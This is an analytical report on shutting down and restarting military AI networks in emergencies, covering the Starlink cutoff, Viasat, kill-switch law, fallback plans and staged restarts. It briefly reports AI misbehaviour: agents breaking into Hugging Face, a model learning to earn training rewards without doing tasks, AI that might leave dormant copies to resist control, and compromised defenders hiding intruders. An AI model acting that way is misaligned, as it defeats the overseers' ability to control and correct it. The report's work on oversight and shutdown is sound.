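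Ukraine and SpaceX cut off Russian access to Starlink in steps, according to The Insider's *No connection*. By 31 January 2026, a new limit cut the signal of any terminal moving faster than 90 km/h. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister announced that only terminals registered on a whitelist would keep working. Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff* dates the disconnection to 4 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, gives 5 February.

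The Russian units fell back on radios, field telephones and slower Russian satellite services. A Russian war blogger quoted by The Insider complained that most command posts had lost their video feeds and were reaching their soldiers over radios that the enemy monitored. A fallback may therefore be easier to overhear as well as slower than the system it replaces, and a measure of capability like the one above doesn't capture the risk of being overheard.

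Russian attacks became less frequent. According to Kyiv Post, Ukraine's General Staff counted 130 to 160 clashes a day in the following week, down from 180 to 200, a fall of about a quarter between the midpoints. The Insider puts the average for January and February at around 180 a day, so it is misleading to compare the 338 clashes on 1 February with the 200 or fewer a day in the week after.

Ukrainian forces attacked in the south-east on 8 and 9 February, three to five days after the disconnection. Estimates of how much land they regained differ by a factor of eight, partly because they cover different periods and areas.

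| Estimate | Period | Area regained |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate in The Insider | Less than a week, two sectors | 49 sq km |
| Data from the Institute for the Study of War, in Antena 3's *Cel mai rapid avans al armatei ucrainene* | 11–15 February | 201 sq km |
| Press estimate cited by DroneXL (2026) | First three weeks of February | More than 300 sq km |
| General Syrsky, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, also in DroneXL | By early March | More than 400 sq km |
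| Pentagon inspector general | Early 2026 | About 400 sq km |

Some of this land may never have been under firm Russian control. OSW notes that Ukrainian sources placed two of the disputed villages in a grey zone between the armies. RBC-Ukraine reported that analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suspected Russian troops had slipped past some Ukrainian positions to make Russia's gains look larger, and that the analysts called the counterattacks "localized and opportunistic".

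It is also hard to separate the effect of the Starlink cut-off from other causes. On 10 February, Russia's own internet regulator slowed Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage. According to The Insider, Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area. Hancock (2026) reported in *Ukraine Advances in Zaporizhzhia After Russian Troops Lose Starlink Access* that a senior NATO official linked the gains to the loss of Starlink, but that was on 11 February, before most of the fighting.

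Accounts of the harm differ widely. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, claimed that Russian troop command had collapsed, while a Russian deputy defence minister denied any effect on drone operations. Both had obvious reasons to exaggerate. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inefficiency but no collapse, because the army still had radios and fibre-optic cables behind the lines.

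The US Defense Intelligence Agency took a position between these. It judged that the cut-off had "temporarily yet significantly degraded" Russian capabilities, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine regained significant territory after Starlink was blocked for Russian forces* (2026). The assessment appears in the Special Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2026), a report to Congress on the first three months of the year. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports from the same document that Russia still had an overall advantage in most kinds of fighting in March. The cut-off very probably helped Ukraine, but nobody has shown how much of the 400 square kilometres was due to it.

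The weakness continued after substitutes began to arrive. By 9 February, Beskrestnov was reporting mass deliveries of Russian satellite terminals to the front, yet Ukraine made its fastest gains from 11 to 15 February. Ukraine's advantage faded later. Новини.LIVE's *Украина вернула 400 кв. км после отключения Starlink для РФ* cites Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, as saying that the situation changed once Russia had adapted.

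Ukraine's cyber units also exploited the Russians' wish to get their terminals working again. They posed as a reactivation service and asked for each terminal's identity and coordinates. According to Mediafax's *Lovitură pentru Moscova*, they collected more than 2,400 sets of data and about 5,000 euros, and the terminals went off permanently. After a lockdown, many people will be just as eager to accept an offer to restore a system. They need to know in advance who will contact them about a restart and how to check that the message is genuine.

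Eight months later, Ukraine had a similar weakness. *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) reported on 22 October that Ukrainian drones were losing their link to Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, above about 160 km/h. Those drones were holding a line north of Lyman, where Ukraine had just retaken 277 square kilometres. Two days later, the defence ministry announced a stable connection at more than 400 km/h (Heins, 2026, *Starshield operations restored to speeds of more than 400 km/h*). In November, *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) still described the dependence on Starlink as a vulnerability.

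The Russian case is close to the worst that a locked-down force could face, because the enemy had arranged the cutoff and knew its date. A military that orders its own lockdown can at least keep the timing secret and rehearse the fallback. But the Russians lost only a means of communication, and their drones, maps and analysts were otherwise as good as before.

### Switching off the cyber defenders

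Automated cyber defence is a special case because the attacker who caused the alarm may still be inside the network when the automated defences shut down. At a conference in September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, warned that attackers can now use AI to chain together minor flaws that defenders used to ignore. He said that the number of previously unknown flaws had grown tenfold and that "static defenses will not work" against such attacks.

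Stanton also described the danger of leaving the wrong agent on. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) quotes him on an infantryman in combat whose radio depends on the network. An agent might cut off that soldier by changing the network's settings in a way Stanton doesn't understand, which he called "an unacceptable risk". In an emergency, a commander has to weigh this danger against the danger of a shutdown, usually without knowing whether the intruder controls the defensive software.

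Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts an hour to break into a network. Uncompromised automated defenders let 4 through, and with the defenders off, simple filters and human analysts let 70 through. A six-hour shutdown would then mean 420 successful break-ins instead of 24. But if an intruder controls the defenders and they stay on, 2,000 of the 6,000 attempts get through. If p is the probability that an intruder controls them, leaving them on gives an expected 24 × (1 − p) + 2,000 × p break-ins, which is more than 420 only if p is above about 20 per cent. The threshold could be far lower for an ordinary system that doesn't protect anything else.

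A middle course is to take away the defenders' power to act, so that the software still flags suspicious traffic but people do the blocking. This removes the danger to the infantryman's radio. A compromised defender could still hide an intruder by not flagging it, so analysts would need a second monitoring tool from a different supplier to compare it with. If headquarters decides to stop the defenders altogether, it should have the analysts at their desks first.

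### Lockdowns that an enemy provokes

An enemy might also try to trigger the shutdown. Nobody seems to have publicly documented this happening to a military AI network, though Ukraine's arrangement with SpaceX had a similar effect. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, expects adversaries to use corrupted data, deceptive inputs and electronic warfare to turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Triggering an emergency shutdown would be another way to do this.

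An enemy able to provoke a false lockdown would do so during an attack, when it does the most harm. Averaging the harm over all nights assumes that false lockdowns are accidents, equally likely on any night. Suppose a false lockdown does 10 units of harm on an ordinary night and 200 during an attack, and one night in 100 brings an attack. An accidental lockdown then does 11.9 units of harm on average, while a provoked one does 200, about 17 times as much. Planners who have accepted a certain number of false lockdowns based on the average may be underestimating the harm an enemy could cause.

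An enemy can fake a trigger most easily where one outside signal is enough to stop the network. Requiring two of three detectors to agree helps, but it protects less against an enemy than against accidents. If each detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, the three produce an accidental lockdown about once in nine years. An enemy who can set off one detector at will needs only one of the other two to raise a false alarm, which happens about once in 50 days. Staff should therefore treat repeated alarms from a single detector as a possible attack on it, and repair or replace it quickly.

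If a single unconfirmed warning only pauses new tasks, an enemy gains little by faking one. Warnings from allies and vendors should come over a channel that lets staff check the sender, and staff should have a telephone number, agreed beforehand, to call back.

Jamming is a harder problem, because a unit whose permission expires can't detect whether jamming has blocked the renewal or headquarters has deliberately withheld it. Suppose drones' permission lasts 60 minutes, and recovering, checking and relaunching them takes two hours. An enemy who jams the link for 70 minutes takes them all out of the air and keeps them out for about two hours after the jamming ends.

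Expiring permission deliberately makes a platform go inert when it loses contact, which goes against one of the main military reasons for autonomy. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, since it makes the difference between "a platform that continues its mission and one that goes inert". But ARI also says that the danger of an unintended attack is highest when nobody can recall the weapon.

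If a unit could extend its own permission whenever it detected jamming, an enemy could keep a faulty unit running by jamming it, and whether it stopped would depend on the unit's own judgement. It is probably better to send renewals over two links that are hard to jam together, such as a satellite and a ground radio, and to let different functions expire at different times. A drone could lose its authority to fire after an hour without renewal and its authority to take pictures after six, so a few hours of jamming would stop it from firing but not from taking pictures for its owner.

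### The Viasat attack

An enemy who seizes the stop channel can shut systems down with genuine commands, without faking or jamming anything. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, attackers broke into a network that the American company Viasat used to manage its customers' satellite modems. They sent genuine management commands to tens of thousands of modems, which overwrote part of the modems' memory and took them offline. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

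Most of the modems were outside Ukraine. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating electricity. The harm to Ukraine's army is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first said there was a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the army had used the satellite link mainly as a backup.

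The modems worked as intended, since they are supposed to carry out commands from the company that manages them. A lockdown needs a channel with the same reach so that a few people can stop every system. Engineers can't remove the risk that an enemy will take over this channel, but they can limit what the enemy could do with it.

A stop channel should be able to move a unit to its safe state and do nothing else. Software updates should use a separate channel with separate keys. The attackers who disabled Viasat's modems could overwrite the modems' memory because the management network could, and Viasat had to ship almost 30,000 replacements. If an enemy triggered a stop through a restricted channel, it would be a nuisance that crews could reverse.

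A network can also limit how many units one key can stop. If ten officers each hold a key for 100 of a network's 1,000 units, a thief with one key can stop only a tenth of them. Stopping the whole network then takes longer, because all ten officers must be reached. If each is reachable 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten are reachable only 60 per cent of the time. Assigning two officers to each group of units, either of whom can act, raises the chance of reaching every group to more than 97 per cent, but it also gives a thief 20 keys to target instead of ten.

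The same thief could also use control of the channel to prevent a shutdown, by blocking a real stop order or by renewing permissions after headquarters has stopped renewing them. This could be the greater danger, because everyone notices when a network shuts down, but a failed stop order may go unnoticed for some time. Keeping the renewal keys separate from the stop keys makes it harder for a thief to both cause and prevent shutdowns. So does a rule that any valid stop order overrides any number of renewals, and that only a person at the unit can restart it.

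### The Clipper Chip objection

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act cite this kind of risk to argue that the law should not require AI companies to keep an off switch. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) calls a mandatory switch a backdoor, a deliberate vulnerability that defenders must protect forever and will often fail to protect. He compares it to the Clipper Chip, a device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the government decrypt them. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in it.

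O'Grady concedes that the comparison with the Clipper Chip is imperfect, because a kill switch puts a system's availability at risk rather than the secrecy of messages. He still considers it the same mistake, since Congress would be solving one security problem by creating another in software that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly use. He also doubts that foreign governments would buy American AI agents that somebody in America can turn off.

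The difference he concedes between stolen access to encrypted calls and a stolen off switch matters more than he allows. Access to calls can go unnoticed for years, and the damage from exposed secrets can't be undone. People would notice a stolen off switch the first time someone used it, and most civilian systems can be restored afterwards. This argument is weaker for a military network, where a few hours offline at the wrong moment may decide a battle.

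Supporters of a switch can also point out that most of the vulnerability already exists. Anyone who runs a model on a server can turn the server off, and so can an intruder with the same access. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 without any kill switch law. On this view, the bill mainly requires companies to test and maintain an ability they already have. This argument fails if the law leads companies to build a remote channel into copies that run on customers' own computers, because those copies had no such channel before.

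In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in the chip that let users avoid the backdoor. They could keep the encryption and make the government's access useless, while the chip still appeared to comply. O'Grady instead describes the 1994 flaw as one that let unauthorised people exploit the backdoor. The chip's history therefore supports a different warning from his, that a shutdown switch for AI could pass inspection and still not stop the model. An occasional real shutdown would expose this fault, which an inspection of the paperwork would miss.

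O'Grady would prefer mandatory attempts to break systems before release, stronger security requirements and clear liability. These make an emergency less likely but don't help once one has begun. For a defence network, his argument is better read as a reason to choose carefully who controls the shutdown. If only the military can stop its own copies, and no outside company has a channel to them, there is no mandated backdoor for an enemy to find.

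### What a rival sees

A large lockdown would be hard to hide. More than a million people have used the Pentagon's chat portal, and some of them would tell someone it was down. Drones would land together, and voice radio traffic would rise as units switched to their fallbacks. In the Starlink case, Russian bloggers complained publicly almost at once, and one posted a video of soldiers using a dead terminal as a lunch table.

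Secrecy still helps, because an enemy who learns of the lockdown an hour later has an hour less to exploit it. But units that don't know the plan can't rehearse it, and an ally who isn't told may assume an attack is under way and respond to that. Cryptographers generally assume that the enemy knows how a system works, and keep only the keys secret. By the same principle, a military could tell its units and allies that a lockdown plan exists and how to work under it, but keep secret the exact thresholds, how long permissions last and who holds keys.

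In a crisis, a rival might also misread a lockdown. It could see weakness and attack while the chance lasts. It could see preparation for an attack, since a force about to strike may also go quiet and move to communications that are harder to disrupt. Or it could conclude that somebody had hacked its opponent, and fear retaliation for something it hadn't done. There is no public evidence about how a government would read a lockdown of military AI, so any answer has to come from older cases.

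The closest precedent is probably Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It used a new message format and periods of radio silence, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously the leaders in Moscow took the exercise. But a change in how an opponent communicates was one of their worries, and a shutdown would cause such a change within a few minutes.

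A message to the rival could prevent some of these mistakes. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar message about a shutdown might state that automated weapons had stopped and that missile warning and the control of nuclear weapons were working normally. It should leave out how long the shutdown will last and which units are weakest. But the message would still reveal that defences were weakened, and a rival already planning an attack might take advantage. Headquarters would have to judge, probably within the first hour, whether a mistake or a deliberate attack was the greater danger.

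Regular drills would make the choice easier. If a force holds 12 visible lockdown drills a year and has one real lockdown in ten years, a rival who sees systems go off should put the chance that it is a drill above 99%. The rival would then have little reason to panic or attack. This reassurance would be weaker in a crisis, when few commanders would choose to hold a drill. Each drill also leaves the force briefly exposed to attack. Staggering the drills, so that only part of the force is without its systems at any time, limits that exposure.

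## What must stay on, and how do units work without AI?

Even if a force has drilled well, an order to stop "all" AI would include a few systems that may do more harm if they stop than if they keep running with a fault. The most likely examples are flight control, missile defence during an attack, medical support and automated cyber defence.

An F-16 fighter is aerodynamically unstable, so its pilot can't keep it in the air unless a computer corrects the controls many times a second. That computer runs ordinary software, but the Pentagon's 2018 definition of AI is loose enough that a hurried officer could count it as AI. A drone flown by a learned model would also crash if the model were shut down, unless it had a separate landing routine. Flight control needs an exemption from the shutdown only until the aircraft lands.

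Missile defence belongs on the list of exceptions only while an attack lasts. Suppose that a compromised system would do 200 units of harm, all of which a shutdown would prevent. If stopping the system does 1 unit of harm on a quiet night, a commander should stop it at any probability of compromise above 0.5 per cent. If stopping it during an attack does 500 units of harm, even certainty that it was compromised would not justify stopping it.

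People can take over medical support if there are enough of them. If one nurse can watch 12 patients with monitoring software but only four without it, a ward of 24 patients will need six nurses instead of two when the software is shut down. The software should stay on until the four extra nurses arrive.

The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for keeping automated cyber defence on. Perez quotes OpenAI's statement that Hugging Face's "security team and agents detected and stopped the activity". A lockdown at Hugging Face that weekend would have switched off the agents that helped stop the attack. This is only one incident, and the statement doesn't separate the agents' work from the security team's.

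### The risk in every exception

Exempting systems from the shutdown may leave a compromised one running. Suppose each system independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised when the alarm sounds. The chance that at least one compromised system stays on is then about 5 per cent with five exceptions and 26 per cent with 30.

More systems usually stay on than are listed as exempt, because each exempt system also needs its model server and data feeds. If each of the five exempt systems needs two others, 15 systems stay on, and the chance rises to 14 per cent. An intruder who has read the list can raise that chance much further by attacking the exempt systems first.

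Lists of exempt systems also tend to grow, because every commander can make a case for one more entry. The lawyers' forecast of waiver requests in the Anthropic removal suggests this. One way to limit the growth is to grant each exception for a single situation and a fixed period. For example, one missile-defence battery could stay on until the attack ends. Staff should monitor an exempt system with tools that run outside it. A named officer should be able to end the exception at once, and should reconsider it as soon as there is evidence against the exempt system itself.

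### Less authority, an earlier version or a simpler system

Some systems can keep working with less authority. A supply agent might still read stock levels and suggest orders but lose its permission to place them. This prevents the agent from placing harmful orders, though people may still act on its false suggestions.

Reducing an AI system's authority is easier if engineers never gave it much access. CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other parts of the US government and agencies from six allied countries. The guidance covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. It recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system any lasting access back in. If staff then disconnect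 the AI system, they lose its advice but keep control of the equipment.

Another option is to have a person approve each action, but this takes a lot of people. Suppose an AI system suggests 100 actions an hour, and an officer needs three minutes to check one properly. Checking them all requires five officers. If only two are available, either 60 suggestions an hour have to wait, or the officers check all 100 in 72 seconds each.

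Human approval may add little protection if it is hurried. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that people question a fast and consistent system less over time, as they move from making decisions to supervising, but it doesn't measure the effect. Kane and Chaudhry worry similarly about articulate recommendations that come with precise coordinates. If officers caught only half of a faulty system's bad suggestions, the other half would still go ahead with an officer's approval.

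Going back to an earlier version works when an update introduced the fault. It doesn't help if both versions were trained on the same corrupted data, or if an intruder is using stolen credentials, and it brings back any flaws that the update repaired. According to Perez, under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring measures such as a move to "a backup system or an earlier version", and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

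A separately built substitute can be much simpler than the system it replaces. For example, a base might replace a learned model with a fixed rule that flags any aircraft approaching without an identification signal. The rule would miss threats that the model could find, but engineers can check exactly what it does. The substitute should share no model, credential or data feed with the main system.

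*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay sceptical of automation, recommends retiring mature stand-alone technology more slowly. It argues that an enemy who corrupts an algorithm can affect a whole network of machines, whereas corrupting one person does only local damage. This is a good argument for keeping people in some roles, though a mistaken order from a headquarters can also spread widely.

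### A PACE plan for a planning cell

Armed forces already plan for the loss of a radio or a satellite link using a method called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). Planners choose four ways to communicate, as independent of one another as possible, and the order in which to try them. In the typical Army plan described in Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026), soldiers use secure FM radio first, then satellite calls, then long-range HF radio. In an emergency, they use an infrared strobe light or send a runner.

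Each step down usually means more work. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) gives the example of replacing an email with a telephone call, after which the recipient may have to write the message down and then type it into a computer. At the next step, the sender may have to write the message out and hand it to someone else to transmit.

Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025), a sample plan for messages between a division headquarters and its brigades, already includes the Maven targeting platform. The primary method is a set of shared online rooms on Maven and the Command Post Computing Environment, and the emergency methods include HF radio, couriers and paper orders. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes the Command Post Computing Environment as a legacy system whose tasks Maven is designed to automate, so a lockdown might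 stop Maven but leave the older software running. Because the card lists both under one heading, staff might abandon the whole primary method and switch to the alternate, a satellite link that carries no free text.

The same method can cover work other than communications. Suppose a planning cell of 24 people loses its AI decision-support tool. The cell normally completes 100 tasks an hour, and its mission needs at least 20. The figures in the table are invented.

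| Step | Method | People on duty | Tasks an hour | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | AI tool | 8 | 100 | No limit |
| Alternate | Older software without AI | 12 | 40 | Weeks |
| Contingency | Spreadsheets and telephone | 18 | 25 | About two days |
| Emergency | Paper maps and runners | 24 | 10 | Less than a day |

Fatigue sets the limits in the last column. In a cell of 24 people, the number on duty equals the average number of hours each person works a day. People can work 12 hours a day for weeks, but they can't work 18 hours a day for long.

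The alternate and contingency methods both meet the minimum of 20 tasks an hour, but the emergency method falls 10 short. If the cell has 120 finished tasks in reserve, it can cover that shortfall for 12 hours. A unit can prepare for its slowest method by finishing some work in advance, and this reserve will last for its size divided by the hourly shortfall.

The methods also need to fail independently. If the older software and the spreadsheets each work 90 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the cell has to use paper only 1 per cent of the time. If both need a network that is down 5 per cent of the time, the cell has to use paper at least 5 per cent of the time.

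Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the Army's I Corps, said in August 2026 that traditional PACE plans "are dead". According to Breaking Defense, he called a step-by-step plan "useless against concurrent multi-band jamming", in which an enemy blocks several kinds of radio at once. A lockdown creates a similar problem for a unit whose primary and alternate methods both contain AI. The unit would lose time trying the alternate, so its plan should mark the first method that contains no AI, and staff should go straight to that one.

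McFarlane's remedy is a network that automatically splits up data and sends it by several routes at once, so soldiers would not have to work through a list while their communications were being jammed. However, if the network relied on AI to choose the routes, a lockdown could disable it too.

### Do people lose the skill?

A fallback is useful only if people still know how to do the work. The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors' clinics had introduced AI that helps find growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

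The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

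The study compared the three months before the change with the three months after it and did not assign patients at random, so the patients or the season may explain some of the difference. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal, which was not significantly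 different from their starting rate.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable help, so they had little reason to rely on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, because its margin of error for those doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points. Together, the studies make a loss of skill plausible but far from certain.

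Military staff could lose more than these doctors did. All of the doctors had learned to work without AI, and the Polish ones still did some examinations unaided. An analyst might use Maven every day for years. According to Soldier Systems Daily, the Army was building Maven into its staff officers' training in March 2026. If the course drops the older methods, those officers will never learn to work without AI.

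The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed sufficient, and resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. It could resume because some people could still teach the method. Resuming the lessons doesn't show how well a new officer would navigate under pressure.

### Exercises without networks

There seems to be no published result from a military exercise in which a force deliberately switched off its AI. The nearest evidence comes from jamming exercises. *'California jammin'* (2026), a blog post that reworks a Breaking Defense report, describes US Army war games in which the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy. No jammer can block every means of communication, but the regiment regularly slows its opponents' decisions and leads them to commit their forces piecemeal.

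The post is a weak source and gives no figures. Jamming also differs from a lockdown because it cuts the links between units but may leave AI running on each unit's own computers. A lockdown stops the AI but may leave the links working, so the force could still coordinate by voice, and its main difficulty would be the amount of work people had to do.

Real operations have also exposed fallbacks that existed only in plans. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) lists the British radio failures at Arnhem in 1944, the loss of satellite and HF communications on the 1991 Bravo Two Zero patrol, and failed FM and satellite links at Nasiriyah in 2003, where friendly fire followed. These cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how often backup communications fail.

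A drill could produce better evidence than either the war games or the Polish study. Over several months, a headquarters could choose at random which shifts work without AI and compare them with shifts that used AI during the same mission and season. It should count mistakes as well as finished tasks, because a tired cell may keep up its output by checking its work less. The AI tool should remain available in case a real emergency begins during the drill.

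### Voluntary guidance and a proposed duty

CISA's guidance on operational technology covers most of what a sound fallback needs. CISA asks operators to list their AI components and whatever relies on them, and to set thresholds at which equipment returns to non-AI control. Any process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual work, and the emergency plan should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. CISA also warns that staff may lose manual skills, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

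The document is written for civilian infrastructure such as power and water, and it describes all actions taken under it as voluntary. A military base that buys electricity from a local utility has an interest in whether the utility follows the document, but can't assume it does.

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service when their AI stops, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Existing rules on emergencies and recovery don't require them to be able to work without AI. He would let each sector set its own minimum, because an interruption does more harm in some than in others.

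He also wants the authority that orders a stop to have its own plan for working without the systems it may stop. In a defence network, that would include the headquarters that orders the lockdown. Institutions should keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. In the planning cell, this might mean printing the current target list and unit locations every few hours, because paper maps are of little use without up-to-date information.

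His proposal doesn't cover armed forces, but the idea of a defined minimum suits them well. If a commander asks for a fallback that can handle 20 tasks an hour for a week, the staff can test that in a drill, which they couldn't do if the request were only for a fallback "as good as possible".

### What readiness costs

The minimum also determines how much of AI's benefit is lost by keeping a fallback. With the older software, each person on duty in the planning cell completes a little over three tasks an hour, so completing 100 tasks an hour would take 30 people on duty, or 90 across three shifts. With AI, the cell needs 24 people in total, a saving of 66.

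If all 24 people spend one working day in ten practising without AI, and four more maintain the older software and the paper records, the fallback takes the equivalent of 6.4 people, or about a tenth of the staff that AI saves. But if the cell had to complete all 100 tasks an hour during a lockdown, it would need to keep the other 66 people, and AI would save no staff.

The objection that fallbacks cancel the benefit of AI is therefore strong against fallbacks that can fully replace the AI, but much weaker against those that cover only a modest minimum. Even with full replacement, some benefit would remain if the AI made better or faster decisions on ordinary days. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* concedes that more human skill and control "might cost more", but defends the expense as necessary for resilience.

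Frequent updates add to the work of maintaining a fallback. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. A new model may change what the tool does and which tasks staff have to take over when it stops. If a unit needs two days to recheck its fallback and gets a new model every month, it will spend 24 days a year on rechecking. It can reduce that time by keeping the fallback unchanged and testing only the changeover.

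Missile defence is the most expensive case, because people may be unable to do even the minimum by hand. The essay on limits accepts that where speed is critical, militaries must use highly automated systems despite the risk. The fallback must then be a second automatic system, built separately and kept ready at all times, which might cost nearly as much as the first.

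## How are the systems brought back?

Every fallback is slower or more tiring than the system it replaces, so commanders will press for a restart almost as soon as a lockdown begins. Restarting is a separate decision from stopping, because good evidence for stopping the systems doesn't show when it is safe to restart them.

The cause of the emergency may still be present when the systems are restarted. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the company resumed its cyber tests following the July outage. Gruetzemacher treats containing an AI system and removing the threat as separate steps, because relaxing containment too early restores the original danger. He warns that a system that resists control might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. Staff in a hurry may also destroy evidence of what went wrong, since wiping a server and reinstalling its software is often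 the quickest way to get it working.

The pressure for speed is partly reasonable, because a stop does harm every day it lasts. Suppose each day offline does 10 units of harm, and restarting with the cause still present does 200. Another day of checks is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the cause remains by more than 5 percentage points. If that chance starts at 40 per cent and each day of checks halves it, the first day lowers it by 20 points, the second by 10 and the third by 5, so the systems should restart after two or three days. If a battle raises the daily harm to 40 units, even the first day of checks is expected to prevent only as much harm as it causes.

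### A staged restart

In a staged restart, staff bring systems back in groups, each once stated conditions are met. They begin by preserving evidence. The data in a computer's memory shows which programs were running and what they were connected to, but it is lost when the power goes off. If staff don't have time to copy the memory before the shutdown, they can disconnect the machine from the network and leave it switched on until someone can copy it.

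Once investigators know the cause, engineers rebuild the system from a copy made before the fault appeared. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did this in February 2026 with a model called Mythos Preview. Its staff saw signs that the model was learning to earn rewards in training without doing the assigned tasks. They discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier saved version and changed the tasks. Without that change, the restored model might have learned the same behaviour again.

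Staff then cancel every credential that the old system could have exposed and issue new ones. Monitoring and the stop channel must be working before any component starts. Staff restart the components in the reverse of the shutdown order. In the earlier example, the model server starts first, then the route planner and the supply agent, and finally the drones. Starting one component at a time takes longer, but if an alarm sounds, staff know which component they just added.

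A small group of units should run before the rest. If the group completes n unit-days (one unit running for one day) without a fault, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the daily fault rate is below 3/n. Fifty units running for three days give 150 unit-days and a limit of 2 per cent. At that rate, a network of 1,000 units could still have 20 faults a day, so it is safer to expand to 200 units next, which would have about four. Three more days without a fault bring the total to 750 unit-days and lower the limit to 0.4 per cent, or about four faults a day across all 1,000 units. This calculation assumes that faults occur at random. An intruder can wait until every unit is running before acting, so the cause of the shutdown must still be found even if the trial has no faults.

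A trial also delays the restart of the rest of the network. With the original figures and a 10 per cent chance that the cause remains, restarting everything at once has an expected loss of 20. A three-day trial keeps 95 per cent of the network off, for a loss of 28.5, which is more than it could save. If the fault, when present, would appear in 2 per cent of units each day, a one-day trial of 50 units would detect it about 64 per cent of the time and save about 12, against a loss of 9.5 from the delay. If a failed restart would do ten times as much harm, the three-day trial would be better.

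No single person should sign for the whole restart. The signatures could be divided like this:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Investigators hold copies of memory, disks and logs off the network | Head of the forensic team |
| Find the cause | A written explanation accounts for every alarm | Cyber defence command, and a reviewer who neither built nor uses the system |
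| Rebuild | The software matches an approved copy, and no old credential works | The system's owner and a network security officer |
| Run a small group | The group finishes its trial with no unexplained alarm | The group's commander and the reviewer |
| Widen | Each larger group does the same | The official who ordered the lockdown |

A system should move to the next stage only when every signatory for that stage has signed, but any one of them should be able to send it back. Reasons to do so would include an unexplained alarm, an attempt to use an old credential, a loss of monitoring, or the original fault appearing anywhere on the network. The whole restored group should then stop, because its systems share the same rebuilt software, and investigators should look for the cause again.

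### SolarWinds Orion

The US government used many of these steps after a cyber attack in 2020. Attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, which many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. The government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. On 13 December 2020, the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, that ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately.

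Agencies with trained staff and suitable tools had to make forensic copies of the machines' memory, operating systems or both before disconnecting them. Other agencies had to disconnect the machines at once. CISA later explained that agencies should leave a disconnected machine on if they could copy it or were looking for a firm that could, and otherwise switch it off. By noon the next day, each department's chief information officer had to attest that the machines were disconnected or off. The report form also included a question about whether the agency had copied them, according to ClearanceJobs (2020).

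Agencies could not reconnect the machines to their main networks or use a repaired version from SolarWinds until CISA gave further instructions. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* also told agencies not to rebuild the machines yet, and to label and isolate backups so that nobody reinstalled the malicious code by accident.

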